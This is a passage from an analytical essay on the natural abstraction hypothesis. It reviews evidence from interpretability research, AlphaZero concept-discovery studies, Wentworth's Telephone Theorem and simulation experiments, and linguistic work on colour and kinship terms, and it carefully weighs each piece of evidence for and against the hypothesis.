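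The bump is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on human writing learn even concepts like star signs. The final fall could mean that machines had replaced our concepts, or only that they had added natural abstractions that people haven't yet needed, which human-compatibility allows.

The curve is also hard to test, because people can attribute almost any disagreement to its early dip. McDougall described a neuron in an image network that responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs, and suggested that a larger network might separate the three. This suggestion is reasonable, but it only counts as a prediction if someone says in advance how large the network has to be.

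Measuring how well people understand a model is also difficult. Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, who was first author on a study that split GPT-4's internal activity into millions of features, warned that features often look more human than they are. In the smaller model GPT-2, the researchers found a neuron that seemed to respond to the word "stop" but actually responded to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". Most uses of "stop" didn't activate it. That feature still had a simple explanation, but the commenter thought many others might have none.

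Current systems seem to have acquired many human concepts early. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this makes human concepts more likely to shape what AI systems come to want. It contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't give our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes because they had no concept of genes. The evidence from current systems counts against Yudkowsky's 2022 description of language models, but it is weaker evidence about systems that learn mainly from their own experience or go far beyond human ability.

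### Whether people could learn the missing concepts

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept that AI systems will have concepts people lack today. *Natural Abstractions* points out that if general-purpose minds can learn any natural abstraction when they need it (claim 1c in the 2023 list), an advanced AI's concepts would be unfamiliar but not fundamentally alien.

In a comment on McDougall's summary, Wentworth predicted that AI systems' new concepts would be of a kind people can use, at least until the systems ran on enough hardware to handle concepts too large to fit in a human brain.

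That limit is hard to locate. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post contrasted the seven or so items that people can hold in working memory with a language model's ability to take in a small book at once. But the commenter also noted that people can understand a long computer program by dividing it into meaningful parts. The limit applies to how much someone has to keep in mind at one time. For example, a person can work out whether an odd number of 50 switches are on by checking them one by one and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even.

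Some calculations are harder to break into parts that a person can follow. The commenter on *The Plan* who said that nobody can explain methanol's exact freezing point intuitively added that a simulation of the molecules does produce it. People can write the program, run it and trust the result, but they can't follow how so many interactions produce the number. An AI might similarly have a concept that people could use by consulting a machine, even though they couldn't think with the concept themselves.

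A concept could also be small enough to hold in memory but take more examples to learn than anyone could study in a lifetime. Claim 1c is therefore about teaching as well as memory, and researchers have tested it with chess.

### Human concepts in a chess program that never saw a human game

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so it is a useful test of whether a system that surpasses people still uses human concepts.

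McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. The concepts included simple facts, such as whether a player is in check, and scores for things like king safety. Some came from Stockfish, a chess program with evaluation rules written by people, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves. For each concept, they tested whether a weighted sum of the network's internal activity could predict the concept's value. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games and checked the predictions on separate positions. They repeated the test at every layer and at many stages of training.

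Many of the concepts became predictable with high but imperfect accuracy, often after about 32,000 of the million training steps and in the first half of the network. After 128,000 steps, the estimated contribution of each piece to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position was close to the value that people teach beginners.

This is good evidence that agreement doesn't require human data. It doesn't show that AlphaZero thinks mainly in human concepts, since information can be present without being used. The tests also used positions from human games, so they would have missed concepts that matter only in positions people rarely reach.

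Some results from AlphaZero fit the final fall in Olah's curve. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict from the network and then harder. The score for material, the total value of each side's pieces, also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues also used an automatic method to divide the network's activity into components, but they couldn't explain most of the components in the later layers. They suggest that these layers may choose moves or compute features that aren't on their list of concepts. A better method might still show that some of the unexplained components represent familiar concepts.

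Separate training runs of AlphaZero also disagreed at times. In a famous opening, grandmasters consider two replies about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply nearly as much. This shows that strong play doesn't always lead to a single style, though the runs could still share the same concepts, since these are preferences between moves.

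### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't have. They compared AlphaZero's top line of play in a position with worse lines from its search. They then looked for a weighted sum of as few components of the network's activity as possible that was higher at each step of the top line than at the same step of a worse one. Each set of weights was a candidate concept.

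Most candidates failed one of two tests. To check that a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it. They used a version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check that a concept was new, they tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of those left, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived.

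Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar already or applied to only one position, so the low survival rate doesn't mean that people couldn't learn them. "New" also has a limited meaning, since the researchers judged it from how AlphaZero's network represents human games. They acknowledge that the surviving concepts often combine ideas that players already know.

In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near its king, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the king enough for White to come out ahead by sacrificing the queen a few moves later, which would otherwise have lost.

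Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
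|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3 if we treat the concepts as independent samples. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

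The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is even less certain. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers raise this possibility, though they think such experienced players would be less prone to it. They did run this comparison on the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much more from studying examples of a concept than from studying random positions.

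McGrath and colleagues found that a superhuman program shares many concepts with people. Schut and colleagues found that it also has some that people don't seem to use, but that experts can probably begin to learn from about four examples each. This is what claim 1c predicts. However, the pupils were among the best players in history, and the researchers deliberately chose teachable concepts. The researchers also found it hard to say what the puzzles for a concept had in common, so people may learn to apply such a concept before anyone can put it into words.

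In an online discussion of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a commenter argued that a system may become less human beyond a certain level of skill, and cited endgame databases, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Some forced wins with seven pieces take more than 500 moves, and strong players can't explain many of them. But a database stores answers without forming concepts. If no short set of ideas could reproduce those answers, abstractability would fail for these endings, and a more capable mind would have no better concept to teach us.

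## Evidence on whether distant information is low-dimensional

Abstractability is a claim about most physical systems, not all, so it could be true even if some chess endings have no short summary. Wentworth has tried to support it with a theorem and computer experiments. The theorem doesn't limit the length of the summary, so the case for abstractability depends mainly on the experiments and what the sciences have already found.

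### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line. The words usually come out scrambled, but the last player can often guess how long the message was, because each player passes on its length fairly reliably. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth models the whole world as a game like this. For example, the heat of a toaster affects a thermometer across the kitchen only through many layers of air. Each layer screens off the ones before it, meaning that someone who knows the exact state of one layer can't predict later layers any better by also looking at earlier ones.

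According to the theorem, information about the starting point of an endless chain of such layers is, in the long run, either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Passing a message on can't add information about the original, and the amount of information can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each layer passes on practically everything it received. Wentworth also shows that only a quantity that is equal in neighbouring layers can carry information without loss. In Telephone this might be the length of the message, and in a sealed gas it is the energy.

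The equality has to hold only in the limit. Suppose you replace a piece of string with two pieces cut to match it, then replace each of those with two more in the same way, and so on, with an independent error of about 1 mm in every cut. After ten rounds you have 1,024 pieces, and a typical piece differs from the original by about 3 mm, but their average differs from it by only about 1 mm. Further rounds change the average slightly, but it carries information about the original string indefinitely.

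The argument doesn't limit how many quantities survive. If every player in the line passed on a perfect photocopy of a thousand-page book, the theorem would still hold, and the summary would be the whole book. Living things come close to this, since an ordinary human cell copies about six billion letters of DNA almost perfectly before it divides.

In the proof, the conserved quantity is the best forecast of the starting point that each layer allows, and a forecast can be arbitrarily complicated. Lang, who co-wrote *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed the theorem and summarized it as saying that you can't keep losing information forever. He called the mathematics "pretty tautological", though he didn't find the proof trivial.

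The theorem also covers only one chain at a time. A toaster affects the thermometer, the wallpaper and the electricity meter through different chains, and each chain might conserve different quantities. In a September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth listed as an open question whether all these quantities could be compressed. Abstractability requires one short summary for everything far away, so it holds only if they can be.

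### The "basically proven" exchange

Wentworth nevertheless once called the abstractability claim "basically proven". Elsewhere he cited the theorem as a reason to expect distant parts of a system to interact only through a fairly low-dimensional summary. *Natural Abstractions* objected in 2023 that the theorems did not show that the summary was low-dimensional.

Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. For a while he had assumed that conserved quantities would be few in practice, because they are few in the physics he had in mind. He now thought this was arguably false in general.

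The critics accepted that our universe has good short summaries at large distances. They thought intuition and examples gave substantial evidence for this, but they advised readers not to count the theorems as significant support. Their advice seems right, since worlds like B are mathematically possible.

### A random network

Wentworth's first experiment, in 2021, used an artificial network of 50,000 nodes on a plane. The nodes were connected to their neighbours in a mesh of triangles, so most pairs were many steps apart, like most places in physical space. Each node's value was a weighted sum of the values of the nodes feeding into it, plus random noise. Wentworth picked two distant patches, of 109 and 129 nodes, and counted the separate links between them using the singular values of their covariance matrix, as described earlier for the toy worlds.

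The slides in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* list the five largest singular values as about 598,000, 121, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. Wentworth attributed the values of about 0.001 and below to rounding errors. He concluded that the summary needed at most seven numbers and probably about three. Comparing the first patch with a third one gave at most eight numbers, and again probably three.

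In both comparisons, the two most important weighted sums in the first patch's summary were almost the same, with correlations of about 0.996. This is some evidence on the question that the theorem leaves open, though it covers only two sums. Other runs usually gave summaries of two to five numbers. When Wentworth enlarged a patch, the number of nodes on its boundary grew but the summary stayed about the same length, so it wasn't just a list of the boundary nodes.

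These results are encouraging, but the count is less certain than it looks. Covariance depends on how much each quantity varies and on how closely they are linked. Two quantities that each typically vary by 0.03 could be perfectly linked and still have a covariance of about 0.001, which Wentworth's cutoff would discard. Dividing each covariance by the size of the variations would have avoided this. The smaller singular values are also probably not exactly zero, since each boundary node could pass on its own faint signal. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a few links dominate, but it doesn't show that there are only a few.

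The choice of weights also affects how hard the test is. With small weights, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and with large weights, a single pattern takes over the whole network. Both cases have short summaries for uninteresting reasons, so Wentworth chose weights at the boundary between them, where he expected the hardest test. However, the largest singular value in the second comparison was about 7.5 × 10¹¹. Signals seem to have grown enormously in at least part of the network, so this run may have been closer to the easy large-weight case than he intended.

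### Gravity between two clusters

The network was a mathematical invention, but Wentworth had originally proposed simulating something realistic. *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* (Wentworth, 2023) came closer by using the law of gravity. Wentworth scattered particles at random in a unit cube, and more in a second unit cube two units away along each axis. The text mentions about 1,000 particles in each cube, but the code uses 500 and 450.

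Wentworth's test measures how the gravitational potential at each of the 450 particles changes when any of the 500 others moves slightly. The 500 particles have 1,500 coordinates, so the result is a 450-by-1,500 table of derivatives. If a summary of ten numbers determined the potential at all 450 particles, this table would have at most ten non-zero singular values.

The singular values fell in steps. A handful of numbers gave the effect to within roughly 14%. Adding a few more made little difference, but then the accuracy improved sharply again. After about 120 numbers, the only error left was the computer's rounding error.

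Standard physics probably explains both the staircase and the total. From a distance, an uneven cluster pulls almost like a single point, with a series of corrections, each fading faster with distance than the one before. The first correction takes three numbers, the second five, the third seven, and so on, so the first ten take 3 + 5 + … + 21 = 120 numbers. This is a good example of what abstractability claims, because the count doesn't depend on how many particles the cluster contains. A cluster of a billion particles at the same distance would also need about 120 numbers.

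It also means that a summary has no definite length until someone specifies how accurate it must be. *Introduction* previews a similar result for systems whose variables follow bell curves, in which the permitted error determines how many numbers the best approximate summary contains. According to the preview, if no error is permitted, a natural latent of an ordinary system of this kind would contain no information about the system.

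The gravity test has no noise and covers a single instant, so small differences have no time to grow. Wentworth warned that the method fails for chaotic systems, and that chaos probably causes much of the abstractability in the real world.

### When the derivatives explode

In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposed simulating soft objects, such as cloth or jelly, and calculating how their final state depends on their initial state. He expected each of the main singular vectors of the resulting matrix to pick out the parts of one recognisable object. The simulation would need enough friction to prevent chaos, but the objects couldn't be completely rigid, because that would make the result obvious.

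The reader first simulated five particles for 200 steps, joined by springs into a group of three and a group of two. A faster version handled hundreds of particles for more than 1,000 steps. Even in an arrangement that looked very stable, the derivatives grew without limit, so the method couldn't reveal any objects. Wentworth suspected chaos at the level of individual particles, though this surprised them both because the simulation had a lot of friction.

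Huge derivatives ruin the test. Suppose that a small error doubles at every step in a box one metre wide. After 100 steps, the derivative is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Nothing can leave the box, yet a derivative that large implies that moving a particle by a billionth of a metre at the start would later move something by 10²¹ metres. An observer who can measure to a billionth of a metre cannot predict where in the box it will be. The method therefore gives the strongest links exactly where the observer's information has disappeared.

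*Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) describes the same kind of failure in physics simulations, neural networks that process sequences, and the training of learned optimizers. The reader's result therefore reflects a known limitation of derivatives and is little evidence for or against abstractability.

Direct evidence is scarce because it is hard to calculate what information survives at a distance. Wentworth had hoped to treat chaotic systems as approximately linear in each small region, but reported in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that this couldn't work. A chaotic system moves far from its earlier states and then returns close to them, so nobody can tell from a small region alone what information it destroys. Brute-force calculation isn't feasible either. If 100 patches of wood in a chair could each be in ten states, a table giving the probability of every combination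 would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

Wentworth later reported that he and Jeffery Andrade had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules, but that this basically hadn't worked. A related calculation on an image-generating network went well, but as of 2022 he hadn't written up either one.

More recent work on networks offers indirect support. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault et al., 2024) examines tables of connections in real networks. One was a map of much of the fruit fly's brain, with 21,733 nodes, and its singular values fell rapidly. If a few large singular values dominate such a table, the total input to each node depends mainly on a few weighted sums of the activity elsewhere. But these tables record direct connections, so they don't measure what remains of a signal after many noisy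 steps, which is what abstractability is about.

### The choice of variables

Before counting the numbers in a summary, someone has to decide what the parts of the system are. The two particles from earlier, which are always on the same side of zero, show why this matters. Suppose they have equal mass and their centre of mass is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2 or from −2 to −1. Whatever the centre of mass is, their separation, x₁ − x₂, is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1.

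Each particle is then at most half a unit from the centre of mass, so both are on the same side of zero. The two positions therefore share at least one bit of information, while the centre of mass and the separation share none.

The effect can be much larger. In world B, where 500 cells on the left each share a value with a partner on the right, the summary needs 500 numbers. If we describe the same world by the sum and difference of each pair, all 1,000 new numbers are independent. The 500 sums then contain no information about the 500 differences, so the summary needs no numbers.

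Wentworth replies that locality favours variables that each describe one small region. He adds that an agent's senses don't mix distant regions either. Changing how we describe the inside of a region doesn't change the information it shares with other regions.

In reply to him, a *Natural Abstractions* co-author doubted that we can separate local changes of description from global ones so neatly, because many overlapping local changes can add up to a global one. For example, suppose we draw 1,000 independent numbers from the same bell curve and put them in a row. We replace the second number with the sum of the first two, then add that sum to the third, and so on. Each step involves only two neighbours, but the last number becomes the total of all 1,000 original numbers. The 500th and 1,000th numbers were independent at the start and now share half a bit of information.

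Locality is a better answer for abstractability than for the theory of natural latents in general. Abstractability concerns information that reaches distant places, so its variables need locations. The sum of two cells on opposite sides of the world and a running total of 1,000 cells have no single location, so it makes little sense to ask what is far away from them. Requiring locations therefore excludes the most troublesome descriptions. People still have to decide where one chunk of the world ends and the next begins, and different choices can give summaries of different lengths.

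### Moderate distances

The Telephone Theorem describes what happens at the end of an endless chain, but most things people care about, like the speed of a gear, matter only at moderate distances. Suppose a signal is one bit, and each layer it passes through has a 1% chance of flipping it. After ten layers the bit is still correct 91% of the time. After 100 layers it is correct 57% of the time, and after 1,000 it is no better than a coin toss. The theorem is correct that the bit is eventually lost, but someone ten layers away could still use it.

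Summaries at moderate distances could either form separate levels or change smoothly. Suppose a system has 1,000 bits, and each layer has a 0.01% chance of flipping each of the first ten bits and a 10% chance of flipping each of the others. Between about 30 and 1,000 layers away, the first ten bits are mostly intact and the rest are useless, so every observer in that range needs the same ten-bit summary. If the chances of flipping were instead spread evenly between those two extremes, the summary would shrink gradually with distance.

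No theorem shows which of these patterns is typical. Another critic of Wentworth's mathematics objected that a related result, about information that many parts of a system share, works only for infinitely many variables. The critic argued that it therefore can't explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth accepted in 2023 that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

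### Where short summaries are hard to find

Fluids are among the best evidence for abstractability beyond the example of a sealed box of gas. A physicist who commented on *Natural Abstractions* pointed out that a few quantities, such as the density and momentum of each small patch of fluid, are enough to predict how those quantities will change. The remaining molecular details are about as random as they can be, so a forecaster can ignore them.

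But even this summary is long by everyday standards. If we divide a cubic metre of air into cubic millimetres and record the density, the energy and three components of momentum for each, we get five billion numbers. That is far fewer than the about 10²⁶ numbers needed to list every molecule's position and velocity, but still far too many for a person to think about.

*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* argues that something like abstractability must be true quite often for science to work the way it does. This is a strong argument about the systems that science handles well, but a weaker one about most systems, because people build successful sciences where they can find short summaries. If half of all systems had no short summary, we would still expect precise theories of some subjects and unresolved disputes about others, which is roughly what we see.

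The social sciences, which Maxwell called a notable exception, may belong to the second group. Two features of societies make them hard to summarize briefly. First, people preserve detailed information on purpose. A law, a song or a scripture can pass through millions of people almost unchanged, so noise doesn't reduce it to a few numbers. Second, people are only a few steps apart. Wentworth repeated his network experiment with random connections, so that a signal could cross the whole network in a few steps. The summaries grew from a typical two to four numbers to about ten or twelve, and summaries for different distant patches no longer reliably matched.

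Wentworth expects real social networks to be easier to summarize than this, because people form clusters and most of their connections stay within them. Ten or twelve numbers is also still a short summary of a patch of about 110 nodes. The experiment therefore suggests that societies are harder to summarize than solid objects, not that summarizing them is impossible.

Another commenter on the experiment pointed out that living and designed systems differ from random ones because many of their parts adjust to keep some quantity under control, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Wentworth replied that this should help, because a system that pursues a goal has to make information about the goal available wherever its parts need it, though he had not worked out the mathematics. If he is right, what an organism or a company is trying to achieve may be easier to summarize than everything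 that happens inside it.

Maxwell suggested asking how much each extra number improves predictions of distant things, rather than whether a short summary exists. He expected the improvements to become small but not to stop. For example, someone who knows the gas laws can still predict a little more by checking for air currents in the box. The gravity test fits this description well, since a handful of numbers gave most of the accuracy and about a hundred more gave the rest.

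The intermediate version of abstractability has the best support, provided we specify the distance and the accuracy required. For most inanimate systems, divided into sensible regions, we can predict distant things well using far fewer numbers than a full description would need. The strong version, in which the summary is also unique and exists at every distance that matters, has little support beyond special cases. For organisms and societies, a summary that leaves out the atoms surely exists, but it may be so long that learners with limited memory have to choose which parts to keep.

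## Evidence on whether human concepts are the world's summaries

Even where a short summary exists, people may not use it. The inhabitants of world A had 499 words for differences between single cells but none for the mean, which was the only thing that mattered on the right. Wentworth's experiments couldn't show whether real people are in a similar position, because nobody has words for patches of a random network, and the simulation of soft objects broke down before it produced anything a person might recognise.

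### What a proper test needs

In a proper test, researchers must first compute the summary from the environment, as Wentworth proposed, and state how accurate it is. They would then record how people sort the same system into categories. This would let them check whether people's categories keep the information in the summary, and whether they do so better than equally simple invented categories.

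Temperature is one of the few cases where existing knowledge is enough to compare a human concept with the world's summary. Physicists can measure temperature without relying on what feels hot, and people's judgements mostly match the measurements but depart from them in a predictable way. A steel railing and a wooden bench may both be at 5°C, but the railing feels colder because steel draws heat out of the hand faster. Most people accept the thermometer's reading once they see it, which suggests that their concept of temperature is closer to the summary than their sensation is.

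On the AXRP podcast, Wentworth uses a water bottle as an example. It contains roughly a mole of particles (6 × 10²³), but six numbers describe where it is and which way it points, and a few more describe the lid. People have ordinary words for all of these properties.

Nobody has made a similar calculation for most concepts, so researchers usually compare people with each other or with machines. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post cited a brain-imaging experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues. The researchers trained a program on the brain activity of people reading the names of tools and dwellings, then tested it on the brain activity of another person looking at drawings of them. The program could reliably tell tools from dwellings for eight of the 12 participants.

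This is good evidence that people from similar backgrounds share concepts. But people with the same kind of eyes and brain might agree even if their concepts didn't help predict anything far away. Agreement between a person and a model trained on human text has the same weakness, because the text already records how people classify things.

Some concepts can't yet be tested this way. Wentworth says on the AXRP podcast that his formulation handles mathematical concepts very badly, such as the concept of a group (a set of operations that combine in a regular way, like the rotations of a square). He considers these concepts clearly natural and expects a later version of the theory to include them.

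### Colour names

The closest existing tests come from research on how languages divide up the world. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) analysed the names that native speakers of American English and of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies had given to each of 330 coloured chips.

The researchers treat naming as a game in which a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. A language with a single colour word is as simple as possible but tells the listener nothing. A language with a word for every chip is precise but complex. The best language for a given balance between simplicity and accuracy has the smallest possible value of

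I(M; W) − β × I(Y; W).

M is the speaker's meaning, W is the word, Y is the colour, and I is the amount of information that two things share. The first term measures how much detail of the speaker's meaning the word encodes. The second measures how much information the word gives the listener about the colour, and β sets the weight of accuracy relative to simplicity.

For example, suppose there are four equally common shades, grouped into two pairs of similar shades, and people mistake a shade for its partner 10% of the time. Two words, one for each pair, have one bit of complexity and one bit of accuracy. Four words have two bits of complexity but only about 1.53 bits of accuracy, because people can't always tell the partners apart. If each shade always gets the same word, one word for all four shades is best when β is below 1, two words are best when β is between 1 and about 1.88, and four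 are best above that.

All the languages came close to the theoretical limit. For languages that the researchers had not used to estimate how often people need to refer to each colour, the average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an older theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour terms. The naming patterns also resembled the ideal ones. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average mismatch was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the older theory.

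The fit is impressive for a theory with one adjustable number per language, but Zaslavsky and colleagues didn't compute the ideal languages from the environment alone. They took the meanings from a model of human colour vision and estimated how often people need each colour from the naming data.

Human eyes discard some of the information that light carries over long distances. A screen can imitate the yellow light of a sodium lamp by mixing red and green. The two look the same to people, who call both yellow, but a spectrometer can tell them apart from far away. Colour words still help to predict facts about distant objects, such as whether a fruit on a tree is ripe. They summarise what people see efficiently, but capture only part of the information in the light that reaches them.

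Later work suggests that the efficiency doesn't depend on human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks developed naming systems that balance accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. Chaabouni and colleagues attribute this to the use of discrete words.

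In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023), networks communicated with each other and passed their language on to new learners. The resulting color naming systems were efficient and similar to human ones. Neither process produced this result as clearly on its own.

These findings make colour naming weaker evidence for human-compatibility. If communicating in words is enough to make a language efficient, it could also produce efficient names for similarities that predict nothing at a distance, like the random colours in world B.

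### Kinship terms

Kinship has a firmer basis outside the mind, because who is whose parent is a biological fact. In 2012, Charles Kemp and Terry Regier published a similar analysis of kinship terms, using complete data on how speakers of 487 languages group 56 relatives (24 of a woman and 32 of a man). About 10⁵⁵ groupings are possible, and these languages use 410 of them.

Kemp and Regier measured a system's complexity by the smallest number of rules that can define all its terms, starting from basic ideas like "parent" and "female". They measured its cost to listeners by how much information is still missing after someone hears a term. For a relative i whom people mention with probability pᵢ, the missing information is

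−log₂(pᵢ / total probability of all relatives who share the term).

"My grandmother" could refer to either of two people. If both are equally likely, the listener needs one more bit to know which. The probabilities came from English and German texts.

Most real systems were close to the best possible trade-off, meaning that few alternatives were better on one measure without being worse on the other. Kemp and Regier also made the kind of comparison with invented categories that a proper test needs. They rearranged real systems, for example by swapping the pattern of terms for siblings with the pattern for a mother's siblings, and the original usually beat the rearranged version.

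But biology doesn't determine which distinctions are worth making. English uses "uncle" for both a mother's brother and a father's brother. If a boy's maternal uncle has haemophilia, the boy is at higher risk because he gets his X chromosome from his mother, while a paternal uncle's haemophilia doesn't affect his risk. Where land passes down the male line, the paternal uncle may matter more.

In a commentary on the study, Levinson (2012) points out that social functions and common descent from earlier cultures also shape kinship categories. Because of common descent, the 487 languages are not independent samples, although the anthropologist who compiled the data tried to leave out closely related languages with similar systems.

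### Many good systems

Both studies found many different systems near the optimum. This supports Maxwell's useful abstraction hypothesis, that there is a manageable set of good summaries, but counts against the claim that only one set is correct.

Wentworth can explain much of the variation in colour naming as a choice between coarser and finer divisions, just as one program may sort a set of points into two clusters and another into six. The ideal colour languages also gain categories in abrupt steps as β rises, which fits his view.

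Kinship terms are harder to explain this way. Northern Paiute, an indigenous language of the western United States, has separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother, but a woman and her mother's mother call each other by the same word. English uses "grandmother" for both a mother's mother and a father's mother, but distinguishes "grandmother" from "granddaughter", so neither system is a finer version of the other. The Northern Paiute system is more informative but takes 24 rules to define, compared with 15 for English, so neither is better overall.

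The 2025 paper *On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming* notes that similar patterns occur for colour, kinship and everyday objects, which suggests a general pressure towards efficient communication. But being useful for communication is different from being relevant far away. Speakers choose what information their words carry across a gap, whereas in Wentworth's theory noise and chaos determine what information gets through.

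*Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment* combined language data with weather records and found that languages with one word for both snow and ice tend to come from warmer places, apparently because people there have less need to talk about either. Temperature records don't depend on anyone's categories, so this is good evidence that surroundings and needs affect which distinctions people make. The study doesn't test whether the line people draw between snow and ice matches the one in a physical summary.

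Variation within a language can be just as large. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza speakers in Tanzania could name only 11.7 of 23 coloured tiles on average, and that the average tile received about eight different names. But when one speaker gave several tiles the same name, 74% of the time those tiles all fell within a single colour category common across the world's languages.

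People can therefore draw familiar boundaries between colours without an agreed vocabulary. Some of the match may be chance, because a word that someone uses for only one or two tiles will easily fit inside a single category. Shared eyesight could explain the rest.

### Whether people's categories are inefficient

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared human categories with the internal representations of more than 40 language models. The human data came from classic psychology experiments and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. It included ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

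The researchers used a standard clustering program to group the items by each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents words. The match with human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper gives an average of about 0.45 for the models' input layers, but that figure is doubtful because the paper's detailed results for individual language models include no input-layer score above 0.29.

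The models reproduced typicality poorly. For most of them, the correlation between human ratings and the similarity of an item's embedding to its category's was below 0.2. Word2Vec, an older and much simpler method that learns from which words appear near each other, did better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.44. It also recovered the categories almost as well as the best layers of modern models. Much of the agreement seems to come from patterns in how people use words, so it is weak evidence about whether the categories are summaries of the world.

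Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more efficiently than people, who keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning. They score a set of categories by adding the set's complexity to the average squared distance between each item's embedding and the centre of the item's category. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always score lower than the human categories.

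However, this comparison strongly favours the models, because it measures distance in each model's own embeddings and the clustering program looks for groups that make those distances small. Suppose a model places robin at 0 on a line, penguin at 6, salmon at 7 and trout at 8. People group the birds together and the fish together, which scores about 5.6, where lower is better. The program puts the robin in one group and the other three in another, which scores about 1.3. If we move the penguin to 1, where human judgements might put it, the human grouping scores 1.25 and the program's original grouping scores about 8.

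The result therefore shows that people and models judge similarity differently, but not that human categories summarize the world inefficiently, because neither the categories nor the embeddings came from a measurement of what matters far away. For 13 of the models, the scores also had no clear relationship with performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

### Words learned from a few examples

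Wentworth's first test of whether a concept is natural is whether people can usually understand it from a few examples, without a definition. His argument for discreteness relies on the same quick learning. For human-compatibility, the question is whether people learn quickly by relying on summaries that exist in the world or on expectations they happen to share.

One example often leaves a word's meaning open. Suppose a child starts out thinking that a new word is 50 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian", then hears it used for a Dalmatian. If one dog in 20 is a Dalmatian and the child assumes that examples are picked at random from the things the word names, the odds in favour of "dog" fall to 2.5 to 1. After three Dalmatians, the odds are 160 to 1 in favour of "Dalmatian". In word-learning experiments, children and adults often extend a word widely after one example and more narrowly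 after three similar ones, though this depends on how the experimenter presents the examples.

Wentworth is right that children need a short list of plausible meanings to learn words this fast, but he exaggerates how much they learn from one or two examples. Toddlers often call other four-legged animals "dog" until someone corrects them.

The plausible meanings of a word don't have to come from the world, either. A child can learn "unicorn" from a single picture, even though unicorns don't exist. A better experiment would teach people two sets of new categories, one computed from the information that helps predict distant parts of a simulated world, and the other equally simple but useless for such predictions. If people learned the first set faster, that would be evidence for human-compatibility.

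### Concepts that follow tools

The commenter who described traditional Pacific navigation, with its imagined third island, used it to argue that concepts depend on tasks and tools, so two people in the same surroundings may form very different concepts if they have different jobs or equipment. Western anthropologists misread the navigators' method, and the navigators found bird's-eye charts extremely hard to understand.

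The two methods are related because, on a known course, the distance travelled and the angle to the reference island determine each other. A navigator can therefore track the angle instead of the distance. Suppose a canoe travels 100 miles in a straight line, and the island lies 50 miles to one side of the halfway point. The island is 45° to the side of the canoe's heading at the start, about 63° after 25 miles, 90° at the halfway point and 135° at the end.

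The navigators' concepts could then be accurate summaries even though they look nothing like positions on a chart. This is consistent with human-compatibility if that claim concerns only which information people keep, but it counts against the stronger claim that the environment also determines the form of their concepts. McDougall suggests that navigators might have been choosing from a fixed set of concepts the environment makes available. That is possible, but this case can't confirm it because nobody has worked out the set in advance.

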